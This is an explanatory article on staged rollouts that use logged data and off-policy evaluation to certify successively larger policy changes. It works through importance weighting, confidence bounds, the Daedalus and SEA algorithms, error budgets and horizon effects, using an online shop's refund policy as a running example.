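# Staged rollouts that collect the data needed to certify larger policy changes

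## What logged data can certify, and why rollouts are staged

Many automated systems repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as which article to recommend, which advertisement to show or which treatment to suggest. Most of them log each decision and its outcome. Off-policy evaluation, a branch of statistics and machine learning, uses these logs to estimate how a different decision rule would perform before anybody runs it. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, name medicine, digital advertising and recommendation as areas where this matters most, because live trials there can be costly or unethical. However, a log holds little evidence about decisions the old rule seldom made. To work around this, the operator of a staged rollout uses the log to certify a small change, puts that change into service, and then uses the new log to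 certify a larger one.

### A log in which one action is rare

Suppose an online shop's automated support system answers each complaint in one of two ways. Action A sends a help article. Action B, which is new, refunds the customer immediately. The system randomly chooses B in 2% of cases and A in the rest. The shop records a success (1) if the customer does not write again within a week, and a failure (0) otherwise.

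A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The shop's present policy is very simple because it ignores who the customer is; a realistic one would treat a £5 order and a £500 order differently. The *logging policy* is the one in force while a batch of data is collected, and a *candidate policy* is a new one proposed for the next stage. Each line of the *log* holds the situation, the action, the outcome and the *propensity*, which is the probability the logging policy gave to the action it took (0.98 for an A, 0.02 for a B). The shop should store the propensity when it makes each decision, not reconstruct it later. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) found that replacing exact propensities with estimated ones degraded plain importance weighting more than any other stress in the benchmark.

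Now take a candidate that would issue refunds in 20% of cases. Nobody has ever run it, but the log contains both of its actions, only in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. The *importance weight* of a record is the candidate's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity:

| Action | Outcome | Propensity | Candidate's probability | Weight | Weight × outcome |
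|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A | 0 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Each refund in the log counts as ten, because the candidate would issue ten times as many. The average of the last column estimates the candidate's success rate. For these four records it is 2.9, which is impossible for a rate and shows how unreliable small samples can be. Over many records, the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose the log has 1,000 cases: 980 A's with 588 successes, and 20 B's with 14. The present policy succeeds in 60.2% of cases. After weighting, the A successes add up to 480 and the B successes to 140, so the candidate's estimated success rate is 620 in 1,000, or 62%.

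The method works on real traffic. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied it to the Bing search engine, where advertisements must reach minimum scores to appear prominently on the page. They multiplied these minimums by a random factor, logged 22 million result pages over five weeks, and used the log to compute what would have happened under other minimums. They also lowered the minimums by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the measured results closely matched the computed ones.

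### Why nearby policies are easy to judge and distant ones are not

An estimate alone does not justify a deployment, since it may be high by luck. The operator therefore computes a *lower confidence bound*, a figure built so that the candidate's true performance lies above it with a stated confidence, here 95%. If the bound clears a threshold fixed in advance, it is a *certificate*. Let the shop's threshold be 55%, somewhat under what the present policy achieves. From the same 1,000 records:

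| Candidate's share of B | Weight on each B record | Estimate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 61% | 57% |
| 20% | 10 | 62% | 56% |
| 50% | 25 | 65% | 50% |
| 100% | 50 | 70% | 39% |

The estimates rise as the bounds fall. Always refunding has the highest estimate, but it is also the least certain because it is based on only 20 records. One more success among them would raise the estimate by five percentage points, compared with one point for the 20% candidate. Douglas and colleagues give the general rule that an action's contribution to the variance grows with the square of the candidate's probability of choosing it, divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing it.

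These bounds assume that the average follows a bell curve, which is optimistic when the log contains so few refunds. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a stricter inequality that doesn't need this assumption. On the same records, its bound for the 20% candidate is only about 45%, and the shop would need more than four thousand cases to certify that candidate.

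The problem gets much worse when a single case involves several decisions in a row. Such a sequence is called a *trajectory*, and the number of decisions in it is the *horizon*. Its importance weight is the product of the weights at every step. Thomas and colleagues show the effect in a standard test problem, in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill in 20 steps. Returns lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion. The largest in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. A textbook inequality that allows for the full possible range gave a lower bound on the average return of minus 5.8 million. Their own inequality, which caps the extreme values, gave 0.154.

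Capping helps with the bound but cannot supply missing data. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that accurate estimation takes roughly exp(*D*) samples, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here *D* is the average logarithm of the importance weight over the cases the candidate would produce. For one decision, exp(*D*) is 1.35 for the 20% policy and 50 for the always-refund policy, which is the average number of logged cases needed to see one refund. These numbers multiply over independent decisions, so with 20 such decisions per complaint, the 20% policy needs on the order of 390 trajectories and the always-refund policy around 10 to the power 34. A tight bound takes more data than this, since these are only the sizes at which estimates begin to work.

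Whether a candidate counts as "nearby" depends on *coverage*, which is how often the log contains the situations and actions that the candidate would produce. A log can contain a lot of random variation and still cover a given candidate poorly. Li found that reliability depends on the logging policy's probability of taking the candidate's own actions, and that how sharp or loose the logging policy is overall is a poor guide to reliability. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible actions, the candidate used only the ten best. A log of 1,000 records concentrated on ten promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records spread evenly over all 10,000.

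### Actions that never appear in the log

A third possible action, C, is to telephone the customer, which the present system never does. If a candidate policy would telephone in 10% of cases, the log has no records of calls to reweight, so those cases add nothing to the sum and the estimate in effect counts every call as a failure. Since outcomes are never negative, this error can only lower the estimate, and Thomas and colleagues prove that the lower bound stays valid. But the bound can't show whether C works, because the log would be the same whether calls always worked or never did. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy estimation, states more generally that the data contain no information about rewards in unsupported regions, and that the usual repairs, such as trimming, typically change the population under study or avoid any claim about the missing part.

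Going further requires an assumption from outside the log, usually a model that predicts outcomes for C from its resemblance to A and B. Such models help where some data exist. In a hill-climbing test, Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combined a model with importance weighting and could accept candidates further from the logging policy than importance weighting alone allowed. Models have a poor record on actions with no data at all. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, trained policies on logs that lacked a fifth of the available actions, and required at least 95% of the logging policy's performance. On a dataset of labelled documents, two methods that relied on a reward model violated that requirement in all 30 runs, whatever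 the quality of the logging policy. Their own method, which required a certificate from the log, met the requirement in every run but made very little use of the new actions.

### The loop

A staged rollout, in the sense used here, relies on each certified step changing what the system does and therefore what it logs. The shop cannot certify the always-refund policy from its first log, but it can certify the 20% policy, at least under the bell-curve bound. It deploys that policy for another 1,000 cases. If the success rates hold, the new log has about 200 refunds with 140 successes, each refund has a weight of 5 instead of 50, and the lower bound for always refunding rises from 39% to 61%. If the shop had kept the old policy for those 1,000 cases, the bound would have reached only 48%, and reaching 61% would have taken about 11,500 cases in all.

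Experiments show the same advantage. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compared a single certified improvement with a repeated one on the hill-climbing problem. With 200 trajectories from the initial policy, one improvement reached an average return of about 0.6. The repeated procedure collected its 200 trajectories from several policies and reached between 0.7 and 0.86. They attribute the gain to better policies generating the later data, which allowed tighter bounds on policies that were better still.

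### More exposure and wider coverage

Software companies use "staged rollout" in a different sense, to mean showing one new version to a growing audience. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) treats the term as another name for phased release. Apple's App Store releases updates this way over seven days, on a fixed schedule. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (Mao and Bojinov, 2021) reports that LinkedIn's permitted steps are 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% of users. Each step increases *exposure*, the number or share of users who are shown the new version, but is supposed to leave the version unchanged. The steps therefore shrink the sampling error in one fixed comparison and limit the damage if the version turns out to be bad.

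In the support example, the two practices are hard to tell apart because giving a fifth of customers a system that always refunds yields the same kind of log as giving everyone a system that refunds a fifth of the time. The difference becomes clear when there are more than two actions or more than one decision. If the new version never telephones anyone, showing it to half the customers instead of 1% gives the shop no more data about telephoning. To widen coverage, the shop needs a policy that takes actions or reaches situations missing from the earlier log.

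Bottou and colleagues offer a way to tell whether an operator needs more data of the same kind or a change in what the system tries. They set a maximum acceptable weight and split the uncertainty of an estimate into two parts. The first comes from having too few records in the region the log explores, and collecting more data in the same way reduces it. The second comes from the region where weights exceed the maximum, and the practical way to reduce it is to change what the system tries. In the Bing experiment, the second part grew sharply as soon as the question concerned values outside the range of the random factor.

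Mao and Bojinov report that engineers often change a feature between stages of its release, based on what they learn from early users. Minor fixes conventionally do not restart the rollout, but a change to the essence of the product does. For certification, however, any change that shifts the policy's action probabilities creates a new candidate, and the earlier records need reweighting before they can help certify it.

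### Two lines of research

The subject draws on two literatures that developed separately. One is *safe policy improvement*, which seeks a policy that, with high probability, does no worse than a chosen standard. In Thomas and colleagues' version, the user picks the threshold and a tolerated error rate, and the algorithm may return a policy below the threshold with at most that probability. If no policy passes, it returns none. They also proposed Daedalus, which repeats the procedure as new data arrive. In a later branch, described in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), the new policy departs from the old one only in states with sufficient data. The main practical complaint is still how much data these methods need. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the amount required for each combination of state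 and action as substantial.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, and its standard algorithms may change the policy that collects the data hundreds or even millions of times. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, coined the term "deployment efficiency" for keeping that number low, and trained simulated robots with five to ten deployments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the number of deployments matters separately from the amount of data because a new medical or teaching strategy must pass slow internal tests before it goes live, whereas a running system with many users gathers data quickly and cheaply. Limiting the number of deployments does not make each one safe, and Matsushima and colleagues hold that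 each policy needs validation before it is deployed.

Kiyohara and colleagues keep the certificate but spread learning over two to five deployments. They require only that average performance across the deployments so far stay above the threshold, so a good early stage allows bolder exploration later. On the document data, with a medium-quality logging policy, going from one deployment to five raised the share of new actions from 3.2% to 6.7% but lowered performance relative to the old policy from 1.10 to 1.01. When the old policy was already near-optimal, two of the 30 five-deployment runs broke the safety requirement.

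## Running the loop: propose, test, deploy, log, repeat

Thomas and colleagues turned the loop into an algorithm called Daedalus. The operator supplies a baseline policy, a performance threshold, a tolerated error rate δ (5% in their experiments) and the number of trajectories to collect before each test. Daedalus keeps a list of certified policies, which initially contains only the baseline.

### One pass through Daedalus

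The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Take the certified policy with the highest predicted performance and run it for the agreed number of trajectories.
2. Put one fifth of the new trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Use the training set to search for a single candidate policy.
4. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set.
5. If the bound clears the threshold, and the candidate also has a higher predicted performance than every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set. Otherwise, keep the list as it is.

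The predictions in steps 1 and 5 come from the training set. They use a version of importance weighting that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimates steadier but slightly biased. The bias doesn't invalidate the certificate, which depends only on the bound in step 4.

For each policy, the search in step 3 predicts the lower bound that a test set of the given size would produce. If that bound clears the threshold, the policy's score is its predicted performance; otherwise, its score is the predicted bound. The search therefore favours the best performer among the policies likely to pass or, if none is likely to pass, the one that comes closest. With few trajectories, it tends to overfit, choosing a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. To reduce this, Thomas and colleagues search only mixtures of a new policy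 with the old one. They set the new policy's share by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set as a trial test.

Sending only one candidate to the test keeps the chance of approving a bad policy at or below δ. Testing two bad candidates on the same data can raise that chance to 2δ, and a real search involves far more than two. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) also tried choosing and testing the candidate on the same data, and the error rates were significantly too high.

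In the experiments, the threshold stayed at the baseline policy's estimated performance. A candidate can therefore pass even if it is worse than the policy now running, as long as it beats the baseline. The only safeguard against this is the prediction in step 5, which carries no guarantee. An operator who wants more protection can raise the threshold after each success. Thomas also points out that Daedalus may never change the policy, however far the baseline is from the best possible.

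### Three ways to compute the bound

Step 4 can use any of three lower bounds. All three require the world to behave the same way during deployment as during logging, but their other assumptions differ.

The *t-test* is the bell-curve bound from the shop example. For *n* test trajectories whose weighted returns have standard deviation *s*, the 95% lower bound is roughly

average − 1.64 × *s*/√*n*.

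The *concentration inequality* is the stricter alternative from the previous section, which needs no bell curve, only returns that are never negative. It caps every weighted return at a value *c*, which the algorithm chooses using a twentieth of the data, and then subtracts a larger margin:

average of capped returns − 2.72 × *s*/√*n* − 8.6 × *c*/(*n* − 1),

where *s* is now the standard deviation of the capped returns. The last term is what makes small samples so expensive. A low cap shrinks it, but also throws away part of the candidate's estimated performance.

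The *bootstrap* draws 2,000 artificial samples from the data, with replacement, and computes the bound from the spread of their averages, correcting for bias and skew. It assumes that the data have the same shape as the distribution they came from, which is doubtful for a small sample of very uneven returns. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a review of work at Adobe, calls the concentration inequality "safe" and the other two bounds "semi-safe".

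Thomas and colleagues compared the concentration inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap on simulated data skewed like importance-weighted returns, using samples of 20 to 2,000. The concentration inequality's 95% bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% throughout, although it was slightly above 5% in a longer simulation by Thomas.

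Overly cautious tests need more data to certify an improvement. In Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem described earlier, the concentration inequality first certified an improvement with a batch of 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap could do so with 50, and the t-test fell in between. Cross-validation doesn't always help, though. Thomas found that it slightly lowered performance with the bootstrap and 700 trajectories in a small grid maze, probably because it kept the search too close to the old policy. Theocharous and colleagues usually reduce the data needed by weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, instead of by the whole trajectory, which keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it vary less.

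Thomas and colleagues defend the two approximate bounds by arguing that the assumption of an unchanging world is often further from the truth than the assumption of a bell curve. That seems fair for a single test at the 5% level with plenty of trajectories. It is less convincing when each test needs an error rate far below 5%, as in a long rollout, because a bell curve fits skewed data worst at the extremes.

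### What happened when they ran it

The previous section described the loop's advantage over a single batch in Mountain Car. Those runs used stages of 50 trajectories. Thomas reports the same pattern in the grid maze at 700 trajectories.

The loop made no false approvals in the grid maze or in a marketing problem built from a large company's data, and in Mountain Car the rate was below 0.6%, against the 5% allowed. The marketing result is weak evidence because those curves average only ten runs. The fixed threshold probably helped keep the error rates low, because once the running policy was much better than the baseline, a new candidate had to be very bad for its approval to count as an error.

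All of these runs used a variant called Daedalus2, which keeps old test data and doesn't have the formal guarantee of Daedalus.

### How errors add up over stages

Daedalus guarantees that each pass has at most a δ chance of adding a policy below the threshold, but these chances can add up over many passes. The original paper put the probability of at least one bad approval in *k* passes at no more than min(1, 2δ). Thomas (2017) corrected this to min(1, *k*δ) in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05 and 20 passes, the corrected bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The chance of a bad approval in the twentieth pass alone is still at most 5%. If the passes were independent, the chance over all 20 would be at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. However, they share a training set, and Thomas left open whether this lower figure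 holds.

Every test uses up some of the error budget, even if the policy fails it. Thomas and colleagues recommend collecting as few trajectories between tests as computing time allows, which lets the policy improve sooner but uses up the budget faster. Their Mountain Car runs went up to 900 trajectories with a test after every 50, which makes 18 tests. Even Daedalus guarantees only that the chance of a bad approval across those 18 tests is at most 90%.

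The remedy is to fix a total error rate in advance and divide it among the tests. An operator who plans 20 tests and accepts a total of 5% can allow each test 0.25%. If the number of tests is unknown, test number *k* can have δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than δ however long the rollout lasts. Early tests then get the largest shares, which is convenient because early logs usually have the poorest coverage. For the concentration inequality, the amount of data needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of 2/δ, so strict tests are affordable:

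| Test | Error rate allowed | Data needed, relative to a single test at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 20, equal shares | 0.25% | 1.8 times |
| 1st, decreasing shares | 2.5% | 1.2 times |
| 5th, decreasing shares | 0.17% | 1.9 times |
| 20th, decreasing shares | 0.012% | 2.6 times |
| 100th, decreasing shares | 0.0005% | 3.5 times |

The bell-curve bound is more sensitive. If 20 tests share the 5% equally, each runs at 0.25%, which raises the factor in the bound's formula from 1.64 to 2.81. The number of cases needed grows with the square of that factor. If the success rates in the online shop's first log hold, certifying the 20% refund policy at the 55% threshold takes about 780 cases for a single test at 5% and about 2,300 for one of the 20 tests at 0.25%.

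### Reusing old test data

Daedalus empties its test set after each approval, so the next candidate has to pass on fresh data. Daedalus2 keeps all its test data, which breaks the independence between a candidate and the data used to test it. Suppose the first candidate passes on the first test set. The operator deploys it, and its trajectories go into the training set used to choose the second candidate. If the first candidate had failed, the baseline policy would have kept running and the second candidate would probably have been different. The first test set has therefore influenced the choice of the second candidate, and Daedalus2 then uses it to test that candidate. Thomas compares this to a scientist who forms a hypothesis from an experiment's data and then tests it on the same data.

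But if the second candidate depends on the first test only through a yes or no, there are just two possible second candidates, and the chance of falsely approving whichever one appears is at most 2δ. This bound doubles with each further answer, so it is useless for a long rollout, but it shows that reusing the test data once or twice can do only limited harm. Daedalus2 leaks somewhat more information than a yes or no, because it also uses test data to decide which certified policy to run.

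Thomas and colleagues preferred Daedalus2 anyway, because its test set grows with every stage and they expected the slack in the concentration inequality to far outweigh the small bias from reusing data. The low error rates in their experiments fit that expectation. The argument is weaker for the bootstrap, which has little slack to offset the bias, although its error rate in Mountain Car was also below 0.6%.

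A changing logging policy also causes problems in the training set. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues, 2021) explains that the usual guarantees for machine learning assume independent records, and can fail when earlier outcomes influence the policy that collects later ones. The paper proves new guarantees for methods that weight each record by the inverse of its propensity, though these guarantees weaken as the logging policy explores less. In a staged rollout, this problem affects only the quality of the candidates, because each one still has to pass an independent test.

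### Bounds that allow repeated looks

An operator with a promising candidate will want to check its bound every day and deploy it as soon as the bound clears the threshold. With ordinary bounds this invalidates the guarantee, because each check is another chance for the bound to clear the threshold by luck. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) replaces the single bound with a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability. The operator can then check as often as they like and stop at any time, and the total chance of error stays at δ.

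The method works like a bet. Suppose a sceptic claims that the shop's 20% refund policy succeeds in no more than 55% of cases. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim on every logged case, each time multiplying the money by

1 + λ × (weight × outcome − 0.55).

The stake λ can change from case to case, but it may depend only on earlier cases and must be small enough that the money never runs out. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching £20 at any point is therefore a certificate at the 5% level.

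With λ = 0.08, a failure multiplies the money by 0.96, a successful help article by 1.02 and a successful refund by 1.76. At the success rates in the shop's first log, the money grows by an average of about 0.24% per case and reaches £20 after roughly 1,260 cases. The older concentration inequality needed more than 4,000 cases for a single look, and the bell-curve bound needed about 780. This comparison makes the bet look slightly better than it would be in practice, because 0.08 is close to the best stake for these success rates, and the shop would have to learn that as it went along.

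*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to logs in which the policy keeps changing in response to earlier results, as it does in a staged rollout. The bounds can be computed without knowing a limit on the importance weights in advance, and one version allows the candidate's performance to drift over time. The logging policy must still give some probability to every action the candidate might take.

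Evidence of this kind also carries over between stages. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that results from different times remain valid when multiplied together, which is not true of ordinary significance tests under flexible stopping. If a candidate's £1 has grown to £8 in one stage, it needs to grow only by a factor of 2.5 in the next to reach £20, even if a different policy is now collecting the data.

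The betting argument applies only to a policy that was fixed before the betting began, so it is still unsafe to choose a candidate with the help of its own test data. When the search proposes a new candidate, the operator can start a new bet at £1 using only later data, and give each candidate its own share of the error budget. Alternatively, the operator can list all the candidates at the outset. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) reports a simulation in which the method followed six policies over 5,000 cases and dropped each one once the data ruled it out as the best. Only the best policy was left at the end.

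The work on logged data described here concerns single decisions. The same bet is valid for whole trajectories if their returns lie between 0 and 1, but long trajectories still produce enormous weights.

### Testing against the running policy

Daedalus's designers compared every candidate with the baseline. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) compare each candidate with the policy running at the time. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), designed for tasks such as ranking search results, updates a new policy after every logged case. It then computes a lower bound on the new policy's performance and an upper bound on the running policy's. SEA deploys the new policy when the lower bound reaches the upper bound, so the next candidate has to meet a higher standard.

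This rule needs much more data. In the shop's first log, the 20% refund policy has a lower bound of 56%, and the present policy has an upper bound of 63%. If the observed success rates held, the two bounds would meet only after about 23,500 cases. Karampatziakis and colleagues propose a rule that needs less data, called gated deployment, which puts one bound on the difference between the two policies. Both estimates come from the same cases, so part of the noise cancels, and the shop would need about 9,600 cases. (Both figures use the bell-curve bound and assume the shop checks the data only once.) Under gated deployment, the operator deploys the candidate once the data show it is better than the running policy, and discards it once they show it is worse.

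Karampatziakis and colleagues tried this on recognising handwritten digits, where the new policy was right about 17 percentage points more often. Gated deployment established that the new policy was better after 657 logged cases, with an error rate of 1%. An A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed only 440 cases, but 220 of them went to the untested policy. If that policy had been worse, the A/B test would have done harm in those cases that gated deployment would have avoided.

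SEA guarantees only that, at any one moment, the probability that it does not deploy a worse policy is at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% with the paper's settings. Because SEA checks after every case, the chance of at least one bad deployment over a million cases could be much higher than 10%. SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same log, a practice that produced too many errors in Thomas's early experiments.

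Jagerman and colleagues never saw SEA deploy a worse policy. They also tested a version that compared the two estimates without confidence bounds, and it stayed safe in every experiment too. It also learned faster. After 10,000 cases on one classification dataset, it had 2,087 more successes than the baseline policy, compared with 1,721 for SEA. These experiments therefore don't show that the bounds kept SEA safe.

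The drawback of the bounds was clearest in document ranking when users' clicks were almost random. SEA deployed no new policy on any of the three datasets. This was the right decision on one dataset, where a method that learned without safeguards fell below the baseline. On the other two, that method improved on the baseline while SEA stayed at it.

In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to simulated driving. After every 39 trajectories, they put a third in the training set and the rest in the test set. A candidate replaced the running policy if the 90% bootstrap lower bound on the candidate's return exceeded the running policy's estimated return. After each replacement, they emptied both sets. In two emergency scenarios, the final returns were 44.7% and 108.2% higher than those of a standard reinforcement learning method, whose performance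 fluctuated during training.

Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, but the test can't guarantee that. With a 10% error rate per test, *k*δ reaches 1 after ten tests, and the running policy's estimate may also be too low by chance. Their system has a second safeguard, a conventional rule-based driver that takes over whenever the learned policy performs worse.

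## Choosing how far each step may go

In Daedalus, the step size is determined by a search for the best candidate that is likely to pass. An operator planning a rollout needs to know beforehand how much data a step of a given size requires, and whether several small steps need less data in total than one large step. For a choice between two actions, a short calculation gives a rough estimate.

### The price of a step

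Suppose the shop's running policy refunds with probability *p* and a candidate would refund with probability *q*. The baseline policy, in use before the rollout began, refunded with probability *q*₀. To compare the candidate with the baseline, the shop can put one bound on the difference between them, as in gated deployment. To estimate that difference, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, multiply each outcome by the candidate's probability of the logged action minus the baseline's, divided by the propensity. A refund has the weight (*q* − *q*₀)/*p*, and a help article −(*q* − *q*₀)/(1 − *p*). In one of their simulations, separate intervals for two policies overlapped at every sample size, so they could not be used to detect a true difference of 0.005, and intervals for the difference itself were much better for detecting it.

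The variance of one record's contribution is at most its average square. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so a refund contributes a square of at most ((*q* − *q*₀)/*p*)² and turns up with probability *p*. An article contributes at most ((*q* − *q*₀)/(1 − *p*))² and turns up with probability 1 − *p*. Together they give

(*q* − *q*₀)²/*p* + (*q* − *q*₀)²/(1 − *p*) = (*q* − *q*₀)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Let the shop tolerate a loss of ε against the baseline. Under the bell-curve bound at 95% confidence, a candidate that looks exactly as good as the baseline passes once the number of records reaches

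*n* = 2.71 × (*q* − *q*₀)² / (*p*(1 − *p*) × ε²).

Either doubling the distance from the baseline or halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed. As long as refunds are rare, doubling their share in the log roughly halves the data needed.

### One jump or several stages

Take a tolerance of 0.01, or one percentage point of the success rate, and a baseline that refunds in 2% of cases. These are illustrative calculations, not results from a real rollout:

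| Running policy's share of refunds | Candidate's share | Records, one test at 5% | Records, 5% split over three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 1,326,000 | – |
| 2% | 10% | 8,800 | 14,800 |
| 10% | 50% | 69,300 | 115,900 |
| 50% | 100% | 103,900 | 174,000 |

A single jump to always refunding takes about 1.33 million records. The three stages take about 182,000, or 305,000 after the shop divides its error rate among the three tests, as the previous section recommends.

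The first stage needs little data partly because it certifies only a small change. A policy that refunds in 10% of cases is only about a twelfth of the way from the baseline to always refunding. Even if we certify that it loses at most 0.01, always refunding could still lose 0.12. The later stages have to determine whether it does, and they can do so with a reasonable amount of data because their logs contain far more refunds.

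Adding stages doesn't always save data. A rollout with a single stop at 20% takes about 294,000 records in total, slightly fewer than one with stops at 10% and 50%. The extra stop is still useful because it keeps the early changes smaller.

The shop can reduce the record counts in the table by subtracting a constant from every outcome. Jeunen and Ustimenko show that this leaves the estimated difference unbiased, because the weights average zero. If the shop subtracts one half, every outcome is within one half of zero, and the worst-case variance falls to a quarter of what it was. The single jump then needs about 331,000 records and the three stages about 76,000. However, a candidate that truly equals the baseline will still look worse about half the time and fail. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes more than twice the data.

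The calculation also assumes that the candidate has no real advantage. If refunds succeed in 70% of cases and articles in 60%, as in the shop's first log, always refunding gains 9.8 percentage points, which leaves much more room for error. Without subtracting a constant, the single jump would then need only about 7,900 records, and the three stages about 6,500. Staging saves a lot of data when the benefit is small compared with the tolerated loss. When the benefit is large, the better reason to stage is to avoid making a big change based on a few rare records.

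### Small tolerated losses add up

The shop could save data by comparing each candidate only with the policy it would replace. The three stages would then need about 84,000 records before splitting the error rate, less than half the 182,000 above. However, each test would allow a loss of 0.01 against the previous policy, so after three passes the final policy may be 0.03 worse than the baseline, even if every test result is correct.

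To keep the total at 0.01, the shop would have to divide the tolerance among the stages as well. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so even the best division requires about 660,000 records. Comparing every candidate with the original baseline gives the same protection and needs far fewer records.

Drug trials have the same problem when each new drug need only be "not much worse" than the last one. Statisticians call the gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one of two measures, sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. The simulated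 manufacturer kept proposing models that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure got worse.

When the test compared each update with the last approved model, about nine updates passed, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. When the test compared each update with the first model, sensitivity ended at 0.779 and specificity at 0.778.

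However, a fixed baseline doesn't protect later gains. In a second simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternately declined and improved. The software started at about 0.70 on both measures. Comparing each proposed model with the first model left the software at 0.749, because a model worse than its predecessor could still beat the first one. Comparing each with the last approved model left it at 0.801.

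Feng and colleagues recommend testing each update against every model approved so far. This rule ended at about 0.78 in the first simulation and 0.80 in the second. When the proposals improved quickly, it approved good updates more slowly than the last-approved rule, and its specificity averaged 0.753 over the run compared with 0.770.

The shop needs no extra records for the extra comparisons. The last stage's log is large enough to compare always refunding with the 2% policy, and the comparisons with the 10% and 50% policies need less data because those policies are closer to always refunding. The shop also doesn't have to split the error rate between the comparisons, because the candidate must pass all of them. A wrong approval therefore requires it to pass at least one test it should have failed.

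### Long trajectories force smaller steps

So far each complaint has involved one decision. Suppose instead that it involves *H* independent decisions, each with the same choice between an article and a refund. The importance weight of the whole trajectory is the product of *H* separate weights, so its average square is also a product:

(1 + χ²)^*H*, where χ² = (*q* − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

This χ² is the earlier formula with the running policy in place of the baseline. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) explains what the average square means in practice. If it equals 10, then 10,000 logged trajectories are worth roughly 1,000 from the candidate itself.

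The second column below gives the average square for a step from 2% to 10% refunds. The third gives how many stages it takes to go from 2% to 100% if no stage's average square may exceed 10.

| Decisions per trajectory | Average square, 2% to 10% | Stages from 2% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 6 |
| 50 | 1.4 million | 13 |
| 200 | over 10 to the power 24 | 26 |

A step that is easily small enough for one decision can be far too large for a sequence of 50. To stay within the limit, the shop with 50 decisions would have to move through 5, 10, 16, 24, 34, 44, 55, 65, 76, 85, 93 and 98% before reaching 100%. The number of stages grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions need about twice as many stages. Collecting more data at each stage helps only a little. If the shop accepts an average square of 100, and so collects about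 ten times as much data at each stage, it still needs nine stages instead of 13.

Better ways of weighting help in some problems but not in all. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can still grow as 2^*H* when each reward's weight includes only the decisions made before it. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't solve the problem either. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that weighting each reward by earlier decisions alone does not always reduce the variance, and neither does weighting by how often each policy reaches a given state. They also found conditions under which the variance of these methods grows only polynomially with the horizon, while that of ordinary importance weighting grows exponentially.

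Estimating a difference directly also extends to longer problems. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates how a candidate policy's visits to each state differ from a reference policy's, instead of estimating each policy's visits from scratch.

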